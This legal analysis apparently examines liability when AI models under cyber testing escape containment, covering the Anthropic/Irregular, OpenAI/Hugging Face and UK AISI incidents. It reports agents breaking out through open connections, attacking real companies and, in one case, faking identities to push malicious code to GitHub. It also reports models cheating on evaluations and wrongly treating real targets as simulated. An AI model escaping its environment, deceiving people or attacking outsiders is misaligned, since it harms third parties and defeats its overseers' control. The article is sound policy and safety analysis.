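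Finally, the outsider needs evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. An outsider that never learns who broke in cannot sue anyone. Once a suit begins, the defendants must usually hand over relevant records, and the outsider may not need to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, compares such a case to one in which a self-driving car runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. The inference is stronger when the cause was an open connection than when it was an unknown flaw, because careful people also miss unknown flaws.

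### The case for strict liability

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are generally uncommon and create a serious risk even when people take reasonable care. Testing a hacking model without safeguards might qualify. The outsider gains nothing from the test and cannot avoid it, and the developer can include the cost of accidents in the price of its products. Strict liability would also give the developer, which knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, a reason to find precautions that no court has yet thought of.

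The Hugging Face breach supports this argument better than the Irregular incidents do. If capable models can find flaws that nobody knows about, some will escape from carefully built environments, and outsiders would bear the loss under a negligence rule. In the Irregular incidents, however, Claude escaped through a connection that should have been closed. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railroad tank car, because ordinary care can prevent such leaks. Anthropic and Irregular could likewise argue that strict liability should not apply because ordinary care can prevent escapes like Claude's.

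Courts also consider how useful an activity is. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Safety testing is among the easiest uses of AI to defend on this ground. Making developers strictly liable for tests but liable only for negligence after release might also lead them to test less and release sooner. Strict liability throughout the model's life would avoid this problem but would be a much larger change in the law.

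Product liability is a less promising way to avoid proving carelessness. In many states, an outsider can sue over a defective product without having bought it. But a model under test is not yet on the market, Irregular was providing a service, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. It is also unclear what the defect would be, since Anthropic had removed the safeguards on purpose. An outsider might argue that the model's recklessness was a defect, and Anthropic's later findings would support that argument. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, explicitly cover software, but they compensate only individuals, not companies like the ones Claude broke into.

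### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA, which contains both criminal offenses and a right to sue, seems the obvious law for a break-in. The difficulty is its requirement of intent. The provisions closest to a test accident apply to someone who:

- intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information (section 1030(a)(2));
- knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage (section 1030(a)(5)(A));
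- intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage (section 1030(a)(5)(B));
- intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss, even without recklessness (section 1030(a)(5)(C)).

Cohen and colleagues think the recklessness provision is a plausible basis for liability. A company that disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it connected to the outside could be disregarding a known risk. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and the staff of Anthropic and Irregular intended the models to attack fictional targets on a closed network. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

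The lawyers cite two cases in support of liability. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled far more computers than he expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage, because the law as then worded required only the access to be intentional. A program's author can therefore be guilty of what the program later does without further instructions. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, unlike a developer that believes its network is sealed.

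In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a customer claimed that a remote software update had damaged his car. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, even though the company had not wanted the damage. But the court was only deciding whether the suit could proceed, so the customer had not yet had to prove anything. Porsche had also chosen to send its update to that car, whereas nobody at Anthropic chose the companies that Claude attacked.

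An outsider could try to close this gap by arguing that the model's intent counts as the developer's, since courts attribute to a company what its employees intend at work. If an employee had attacked a real company after recognizing it as real, as Opus 4.7 did, the employer could hardly plead ignorance. But a model is not an employee or even a legal person, and courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly. The outsider's argument would be stronger if a developer kept running tests after it knew that its models regularly escaped, because a result can look intended when someone knows it is almost certain to follow. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control, which might establish a pattern, depending on when OpenAI learned of each one.

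Section 1030(g) lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation. The conduct must have caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year or one of a few other harms, such as a physical injury or a threat to public safety. The losses can include the cost of investigating a break-in, restoring data and revenue lost while a service was down. Most companies would reach $5,000 after a few days of investigation, so the threshold would exclude few outsiders. In a negligence claim, by contrast, a court might reject the same costs as purely financial. The outsider must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

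The section also bars suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. A developer would argue that a model that gets out of its test is badly designed software, so the outsider's claim is barred. The outsider would reply that it is suing over a break-in, and that leaving a network connected is a mistake in operating software, not in designing it. That reply seems stronger for the Irregular incidents than for the Hugging Face breach, where the model got out through a flaw in the software itself. In any case, an outsider that can show only carelessness, and not intentional access, has no claim under the CFAA.

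Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 makes prosecution more likely without making conviction easier. It directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Prosecutors could apply this to a developer, since testing an agent involves using AI. But the word "illegally" limits the order to conduct that already violates the statute, which requires intent, and a president cannot remove that requirement by order. Prosecutors may also be cautious unless they find evidence of something worse than an accident, because prosecuting a developer over a test that went wrong would discourage others from joining the order's voluntary tests.

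Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and how they meant to contain the model. A company can use this record to rebut a claim of recklessness, but the record can also show that the company knew of the danger, so it helps only if the precautions were good.

### California's AB 316 and the lawsuits so far

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, this would apply to Anthropic as Claude's developer and probably to Irregular as a user.

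The law removes a defense but does not create a new claim, so the outsider must still prove everything that its claim requires. The law helps in a negligence case because a defendant might otherwise argue that the model's decision was an unforeseeable event that broke the link between the defendant's own mistake and the harm. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the other participant was at fault. The law probably helps less where a statute requires knowledge or intent, because a defendant who says "we did not know that the model was on the internet" is denying part of the outsider's case, and that denial does not depend on the AI's autonomy.

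A court in San Francisco may soon have to decide this, because Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI there on September 29 over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which applies to a person who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to counter the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

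LASST was not a victim of the hack, so it also has to show that it has standing to sue. Its case depends on California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, the group claims that it had to divert resources to explain the incident to regulators and the public. The argument has some support, since in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss. The court also required the organization to have been pursuing an existing mission and not merely preparing its lawsuit, and OpenAI is likely to contest whether LASST meets that requirement.

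LASST's founder told Politico that he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue (reproduced in California Political Review as *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried unsuccessfully to invest $100 million in the company after the attack, and that Nvidia then agreed to buy it. A victim that does business with AI developers may prefer a good relationship with them to damages, while a hospital or a small manufacturer would have less reason not to sue.

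California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a court order, the surrender of any improper profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two defendants, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could reach a much larger sum by counting every customer who read a misleading statement, and the surrender of profits might cost OpenAI more than either. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

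Neither suit would do much for an outsider whose equipment was damaged. LASST wants a court order to stop unauthorized access and change OpenAI's practices. The state is seeking penalties that would not go to the victims, although it has also asked the court to restore any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

No lawsuit against Anthropic or Irregular over these tests appears to be public. However, California's attorney general said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic has not named the organizations that Claude attacked. It said in July that it was working with two of them to repair the damage, and it may have compensated them privately. Their losses may also have been too small to be worth a lawsuit. The victims may therefore have had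 valid claims even though none is known to have sued.

### Dividing the $100 million

Suppose the outsider in the hypothetical accident sues for negligence and wins. The court finds the developer 60 percent at fault, for supplying an unsafeguarded model without checking the network, and the evaluator 40 percent at fault, for leaving the connection open. The government institute pays nothing, because its approval of the plan was a discretionary function. The developer's share is $60 million and the evaluator's is $40 million, but the evaluator has only $15 million.

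Under joint and several liability, the outsider can recover the whole $100 million from the developer. The developer then claims a $40 million contribution from the evaluator but gets only $15 million, so it bears $85 million of the loss. Under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, the outsider gets $60 million from the developer and $15 million from the evaluator, and bears the remaining $25 million.

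Now consider a contract that caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $5 million, including claims for contribution. Under joint and several liability, a developer that has paid the full amount recovers only $5 million and bears the other $95 million. The evaluator remains solvent, with $10 million left. But the cap does not bind the outsider, which could collect the evaluator's $15 million first and the other $85 million from the developer. The evaluator would then be bankrupt despite the cap. Under several liability, the cap makes no difference to this loss because the developer pays only its own share and has nothing to claim back.

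| Rule for the $100 million loss | Developer bears | Evaluator bears | Outsider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, no cap | $85 million | $15 million | nothing |
| Several liability, with or without the cap | $60 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Joint and several, $5 million cap, outsider collects only from the developer | $95 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Joint and several, $5 million cap, outsider collects from the evaluator first | $85 million | $15 million | nothing |

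In the $2 billion version, the developer pays $1.985 billion under joint and several liability without a cap. Under several liability it pays $1.2 billion, and $785 million of the outsider's loss goes uncompensated. An evaluator that wants protection from outsiders' claims therefore needs an indemnity from the developer.

States differ on which rule applies. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as wrecked equipment. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole sum only if it is more than 50 percent at fault. If the jury found the developer 60 percent at fault, the developer would owe all $100 million. If the jury instead put 40 percent on the developer and 60 percent on the evaluator, the developer would owe only $40 million, the evaluator could pay only $15 million, and the outsider would be $45 million short. A developer in Texas would therefore have a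 strong reason to blame its evaluator.

Lior argues that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that other companies should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. In this example, joint and several liability has roughly that effect without any special rule for AI, because the developer is the only participant with enough money to pay the damages.

### Contracts, the halt and METR's investigation

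Contracts between developers and evaluators appear to be mostly private. Anthropic's accounts of the incidents do not mention an indemnity, a cap or insurance in its arrangements with Irregular, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest to their position. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns that the company could be sued over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the filing describes uncertainty about how far contracts protect the company. That warning concerns agents that act for users, but the same uncertainty applies to contracts with evaluators.

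Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether agreements with AI companies, evaluators and hosts require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread. Such a clause would cost little and would let a company limit its losses early, but it would help only companies that have a contract with someone involved. The organizations that Claude attacked learned of the break-ins because Anthropic looked for them.

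Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it started its review and found the first suspicious transcripts. It soon restarted the internal evaluations, and by August 31 it had also resumed the external ones under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions.

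By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model. Before starting, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when it cannot. The prompt must state which targets are in scope. It must also instruct the model not to use the internet, since telling it that there is no internet access is not enough. During the run, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise. A test that needs the internet requires separate arrangements with Anthropic. Anthropic's models had also caused trouble in a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given Claude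 internet access.

These conditions may change liability as well as security. If an evaluator promises to verify its network and forgets, the developer can sue it for breach of contract without having to argue about what was reasonable. An outsider could cite the conditions as evidence of what careful evaluators do. This would put more of the fault on evaluators in future accidents, unless developers take on duties too. A small non-profit may also find constant monitoring harder to afford than a company like Irregular would.

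The halt is only weak evidence that fear of liability reduces participation. Anthropic gave containment as the reason, and the halt came before any outsider was known to have made a claim. It lasted at most about five and a half weeks, and Anthropic did not give up on outside evaluators afterwards. It signed an agreement with another one, METR, for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

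METR's access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but it could still decline an extension if the findings became uncomfortable.

The investigation creates some legal risk for everyone involved. METR may conclude that Anthropic, Irregular or both failed to take reasonable care, and an outsider's lawyers would want to see that conclusion and the documents behind it. If METR finds against Irregular, Irregular could also lose customers and might respond by suing METR. Anthropic does not say in its description of the agreement who would pay for METR's defense.

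## The UK AI Security Institute's tests on the open internet

In July 2026, Britain's AISI had an incident involving agents to which it had deliberately given internet access. In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed the same month, Claude got out of Irregular's test environment through a connection unintentionally left open. Because AISI is part of the British state, a victim of its incident would also have to deal with the law on suing governments, which differs between British and American courts.

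### What happened

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, AISI let them use the internet to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

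In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. A human reviewer rejected the code. A user who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm.

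AISI's security team discovered the activity on July 28, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing its report on August 4, AISI notified GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

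AISI researchers have since repeated the test in simulation and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A victim could use these findings against Anthropic as well as AISI, because they suggest that both the model and the test's design contributed to the danger.

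### Suing the Crown

AISI's website describes it as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair addressed the AI minister at a ministry with a different name, so the government may have reorganized the department. The change would make little difference to a victim, because AISI is still part of a ministry rather than a separate company, and its employees are servants of the Crown, the legal name for the central government. A victim unsure which department to sue can sue the Attorney General.

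Until 1947, nobody could sue the Crown for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. Victims sued an individual official instead, and the government usually paid. The House of Lords criticized this practice in *Adams v Naylor* (1946), a case about two boys who wandered into a wartime minefield, because the officer the government put forward as defendant might have done nothing wrong. Parliament then passed the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Section 2 makes the Crown liable, as a private person would be, for torts by its servants or agents and for breaches of the duties that come with controlling property.

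The Crown is liable for the conduct of a servant or agent only if that person would also be liable. The "agents" in the Act are people and companies, not AI agents. A maintainer who received false messages therefore could not hold the Crown liable on the ground that Mythos 5 committed deceit. The maintainer would have to show that a human employee was at fault.

AISI's own report would help him. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had built live monitoring for the runs. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

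AISI also had some warning. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI (2026) published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. AISI could reply that internet access was common practice in such tests, but that reply will be weaker next time because AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

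The government might argue that it owes no duty to people whom an autonomous agent attacks. The closest precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Three officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers had control over the boys and could foresee that they would try to escape by boat. AISI had at least as much control over its agents, though it is less obvious which of the internet's millions of users were in danger.

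The 1947 Act has no equivalent of the FTCA's discretionary function exception. British judges are still reluctant to second-guess how ministers set priorities or divide public money. But in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), in which police officers had knocked over an elderly passer-by while arresting a suspect, the Supreme Court confirmed that public bodies are generally liable for harm they cause on the same principles as everyone else. A British victim could therefore argue in court that AISI's decision to allow internet access was careless, whereas an American court would probably treat the same decision by CAISI as protected by the exception.

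British law allows less recovery for financial losses. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on other metal it could not melt during the power cut. If an agent destroyed a company's machines, the company could claim for the machines and the resulting loss of income, but if the agent only made the company's website unavailable, a negligence claim would probably fail.

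No one appears to have a substantial negligence claim over the July incident, because negligence requires damage and AISI found none. The maintainers may have a better claim under data protection law, because the agent researched them as individuals. A person can claim compensation from a government department for distress caused by unlawful use of their personal data. The maintainers would still have to prove distress, and awards are usually small.

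### The Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is Britain's main law against hacking. Unlike the CFAA, it creates only criminal offenses and gives victims no right to sue. Under section 1, it is an offense to make a computer perform a function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Under section 3, it is an offense to do something to a computer that one knows is unauthorized, either intending to impair the operation of a computer or being reckless about whether the act will do so. Both offenses can apply to someone in Britain who attacks a computer abroad.

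AISI's staff knew that their agents could reach the internet, but nothing in AISI's report suggests that they knew the agents would target real people. Not knowing this would probably protect them from conviction. An official who saw the attack on the GitHub project and then restarted the agent unchanged would have a weaker defence.

The Act has no general exemption for Crown staff. Section 10 preserves police search powers and other legal authority, such as an intelligence officer's warrant to hack a suspect's phone. AISI's researchers would not normally have such authority.

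AISI employees might instead rely on the British courts' presumption that a statute does not bind the Crown unless its wording states or clearly implies that it does. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court held on this ground that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply in state prisons. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), the same presumption protected an individual who had driven a locomotive too fast on Crown business. But prosecutors would point out that Parliament has passed detailed laws to authorize hacking by the police and intelligence services. It would have had little need for them if the 1990 Act did not apply to officials on duty.

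A private partner would have more difficulty using this argument. Irregular, for example, has worked with AISI to study how much computing power AI agents need for cyber tasks. Its employees are not Crown servants, and a government contract would not automatically give them the Crown's protection. AISI also cannot give them permission to enter someone else's computer, because only a person entitled to control access to that computer can do so. As passed, the Act contained no defense for security research, so a private tester in a joint test would depend mainly on the requirement of knowledge.

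### When the victim is in the United States

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states immune from lawsuits in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. The tort exception covers claims for money over injury, death or property damage that occurs in the United States and is caused by the wrongful conduct of a foreign state or its employees. It excludes claims based on discretionary functions, misrepresentation or deceit, so a maintainer who sued over the fake identities would probably lose immediately.

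An outsider whose servers were destroyed has a better claim, but it may fail if part of the tort happened abroad. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his activity for months. A federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because the tort exception applies only if the whole tort occurs in the United States, and the alleged planning and sending of the spyware had occurred abroad. If AISI's staff in London carelessly left a connection open and the agent destroyed servers in Virginia, only the damage would have occurred in the United States. The outsider might do better if AISI had run the test on rented servers in the United States, but a court could still find that the important decisions happened in London.

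Another exception, for commercial activity, can apply to acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States. In *Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an activity is commercial if private companies do the same kind of thing, whatever the state's purpose. The outsider could point out that private evaluators also test models. Britain would reply that AISI does research for public safety and sells nothing. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a businessman who accused Qatar of hacking his email relied on both exceptions. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments, but the case concerned alleged espionage, which looks less like ordinary business than testing does.

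Lowenstein Sandler thinks that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal basis for a claim, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms. Opening an account on a commercial website looks much more like ordinary business than running a government test does, so immunity might not block a claim by GitHub. But GitHub would have to show that the British government was a party to the contract, even though no official had decided to open the account. GitHub would also have little to gain, since its losses appear small and its owner, Microsoft, has a research partnership with AISI.

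Even if an American outsider won in a US court, it could generally seize only property that Britain used there for commercial activity, which excludes the embassy. It may do better to sue in London, since the 1947 Act is not limited to British victims or to damage in Britain. The court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, but it could apply English law instead, as the Supreme Court did in *Zubaydah v Foreign Office* (2023) to claims that British intelligence officers had been complicit in a prisoner's mistreatment abroad. An American who loses in London usually has to pay part of the government's legal costs, which could discourage smaller claims.

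### Who may approve an indemnity

A developer or evaluator might ask AISI to cover such claims. The Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money* treats an indemnity as a contingent liability, meaning a cost that depends on an uncertain future event. A department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, is responsible for the decision to give one. The department may accept some liabilities in the normal course of business, within limits delegated by the Treasury. It needs the Treasury's approval for anything beyond those limits, and for anything novel, contentious or likely to set an expensive precedent. An indemnity for hacking tests without safeguards would probably be novel and contentious. The Treasury would want to know why the government should carry the risk, how large it is and how the department would pay.

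If a department plans to take on a contingent liability of more than £300,000 (roughly $400,000) outside its normal business and without specific statutory authority, the minister normally presents a written minute to Parliament. The department then waits 14 sitting days before taking on the liability, except in urgent cases. If a member of Parliament objects, the department normally waits until it has considered the objection. The minister can notify committee chairs in confidence if the details are sensitive.

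Under the Anti-Deficiency Act, an American agency generally needs authority from a statute to promise an unlimited indemnity, whereas a British department can promise one with Treasury approval and notice to Parliament.

The waiting period could be a problem for pre-deployment tests. Parliament often sits four days a week, so 14 sitting days take about three and a half weeks, and much longer over the summer. A developer that wants to release a model in a month would probably not wait for an indemnity that covered only that model. A standing indemnity with a maximum sum would avoid this delay because Parliament would need to consider it only once.

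The handbook also warns departments that letters of comfort, in which an official offers reassurance without a formal guarantee, can still create obligations. AI agents could cause a similar problem by accepting online terms that contain an unlimited indemnity. A court might well hold that an agent cannot bind the department, but AISI would avoid the question by preventing its agents from opening accounts.

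### Agreements with developers and other governments

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers whose models AISI tests, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These are mostly statements of shared aims and intended cooperation rather than enforceable contracts, and they do not appear to allocate liability. More detailed agreements on access and confidentiality may do so, but AISI does not seem to have published any.

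If no such terms exist, the general law would divide any loss, as it may under CAISI's memoranda. Developers can also withdraw from testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, and that the White House later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other new models until US authorities had tested them. Neither episode shows that fear of claims kept developers away, since AISI's director wrote that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and American officials wanted to review the later models first. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October.

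AISI reduced its testing for longer than the developers did. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could not resume most of its work until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During those two months, it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It made these changes in response to a security failure and did not mention liability as a reason for the pause.

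Liability is a further problem when several governments test models together. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. An international network of institutes has also run joint exercises with AI agents. None of these bodies appears to have published liability terms for their joint tests.

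If AISI and CAISI were equally at fault for $100 million of damage in Britain, an injured outsider could collect the full amount from the Crown, which would then seek $50 million from the United States. The FTCA would probably not help the Crown recover that share, since the damage happened abroad, so the two governments would have to negotiate.

Governments have solved this problem for visiting soldiers. Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, the host country handles claims from local people for damage caused by visiting troops on official duty. If the visiting country alone was responsible, it normally pays 75 percent and the host pays 25 percent. If both were responsible, they split the cost equally. A similar clause for joint AI tests would let an outsider harmed by a test bring the claim to its own government, and each institute would know its share beforehand.

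### The accident in Britain and the United States

Now suppose AISI's own staff run the test in the hypothetical accident, without an outside evaluator, and carelessly leave the connection open. The outsider loses $100 million. A court finds the staff 80 percent at fault and the developer 20 percent, because the developer knew its model tended to attack real targets and failed to warn AISI.

If the outsider is in Britain, it can recover the full $100 million from the Crown, since English law applies joint and several liability here. The Crown can then recover $20 million from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The remaining $80 million is about as much as AISI's annual budget, if CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of it. Britain has no equivalent of the American Judgment Fund, so the department would have to pay from its own budget or ask the Treasury for more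 money. A large award could therefore reduce AISI's later testing.

An American outsider could get the same result by suing in London, if the court reached the same findings. If it sued in the United States, the British government would probably be immune, leaving the developer as the only defendant. The table assumes that an American state with several liability would still count the immune government's share of the fault.

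| Outsider and court | British government bears | Developer bears | Outsider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or American outsider, English court | $80 million | $20 million | nothing |
| American outsider, US court, joint and several liability | nothing at first | $100 million at first | nothing |
| American outsider, US court, several liability | nothing | $20 million | $80 million |

In the second row, the developer could ask an English court to order the Crown to contribute $80 million. In the third row, the outsider could try to recover the remaining $80 million in London. In the $2 billion version, every figure is 20 times larger, because the 1947 Act has no cap. The Crown could pay its $1.6 billion share, but a developer that had to pay the full $2 billion first might go bankrupt before an English court ruled on its claim. A developer with most of its business in the United States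 therefore has good reason to ask for an indemnity before it gives AISI a model without safeguards.

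## Safe harbors and insurance for outside evaluators

A private evaluator has neither a state's immunity nor a large developer's money, so researchers have asked for safe harbors, which are promises or laws that protect people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. An evaluator might want protection from legal action by the developer whose model it tests, by prosecutors, and by outsiders whom the test harms. Most existing safe harbor texts protect it only from the developer.

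### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal, and hundreds of people signed an open letter making the same request. The proposal concerned released models, which anyone with an account could test. Researchers often have to get a model to break its own rules to test its safeguards, but most developers' terms of service prohibited this. A developer could sue researchers who did it for breach of contract or close their accounts.

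Account closures were the more immediate threat. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and had trouble opening new accounts because the company blocked his credit cards and email addresses.

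Researchers also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It was unclear whether either law applied to someone who used a prompt to get around a chatbot's safeguards, but OpenAI had already accused the *New York Times* of hacking in a dispute over how the newspaper tested OpenAI's model.

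The CFAA is probably less of a threat to researchers who only break a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the act when he searched a database for a purpose his department prohibited, because he was allowed to use the database. Suspended researchers who open new accounts face more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation because a company had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

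Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, waive conflicting terms of service, and, if someone else sued the researcher, say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical promise, the developer would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer independently reviewed access, and let researchers appeal suspensions. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly, usually keeping them confidential for up to 90 days.

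Under these promises, the developer would agree not to sue the researcher and to speak up for her, but if a third party won damages from her, she would have to pay them herself. None of the promises is therefore an indemnity, although the paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying" for safety research.

### What developers have offered

Some developers already had safe harbors in 2024, mostly for conventional security research such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company could hardly rely on its safe harbor. OpenAI extended its policy to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

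Developers have since become more open to safety research. OpenAI (2026) started paying for reports of safety and abuse problems that do not count as security flaws. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions had caused difficulties for good-faith work and let security researchers apply for more permissive models. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides wording for companies that run flaw-reporting programs. A company that uses it exempts good-faith AI research from its conflicting terms and promises not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that she acted in good faith. These promises cover only research on systems the company owns or controls.

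These policies remain voluntary. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) also supports safe harbors for outside evaluators.

### Prosecutors and copyright law

A developer cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge a researcher. But in 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety.

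This policy gives only partial protection. It guides federal prosecutors but not state ones, it creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also fits test accidents poorly. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server during a test, the evaluator was not trying to find flaws in that server, and an evaluator that never checked its network connection may struggle to show that it designed the test to avoid harm. The evaluator's better defense is probably that it never intended the break-in.

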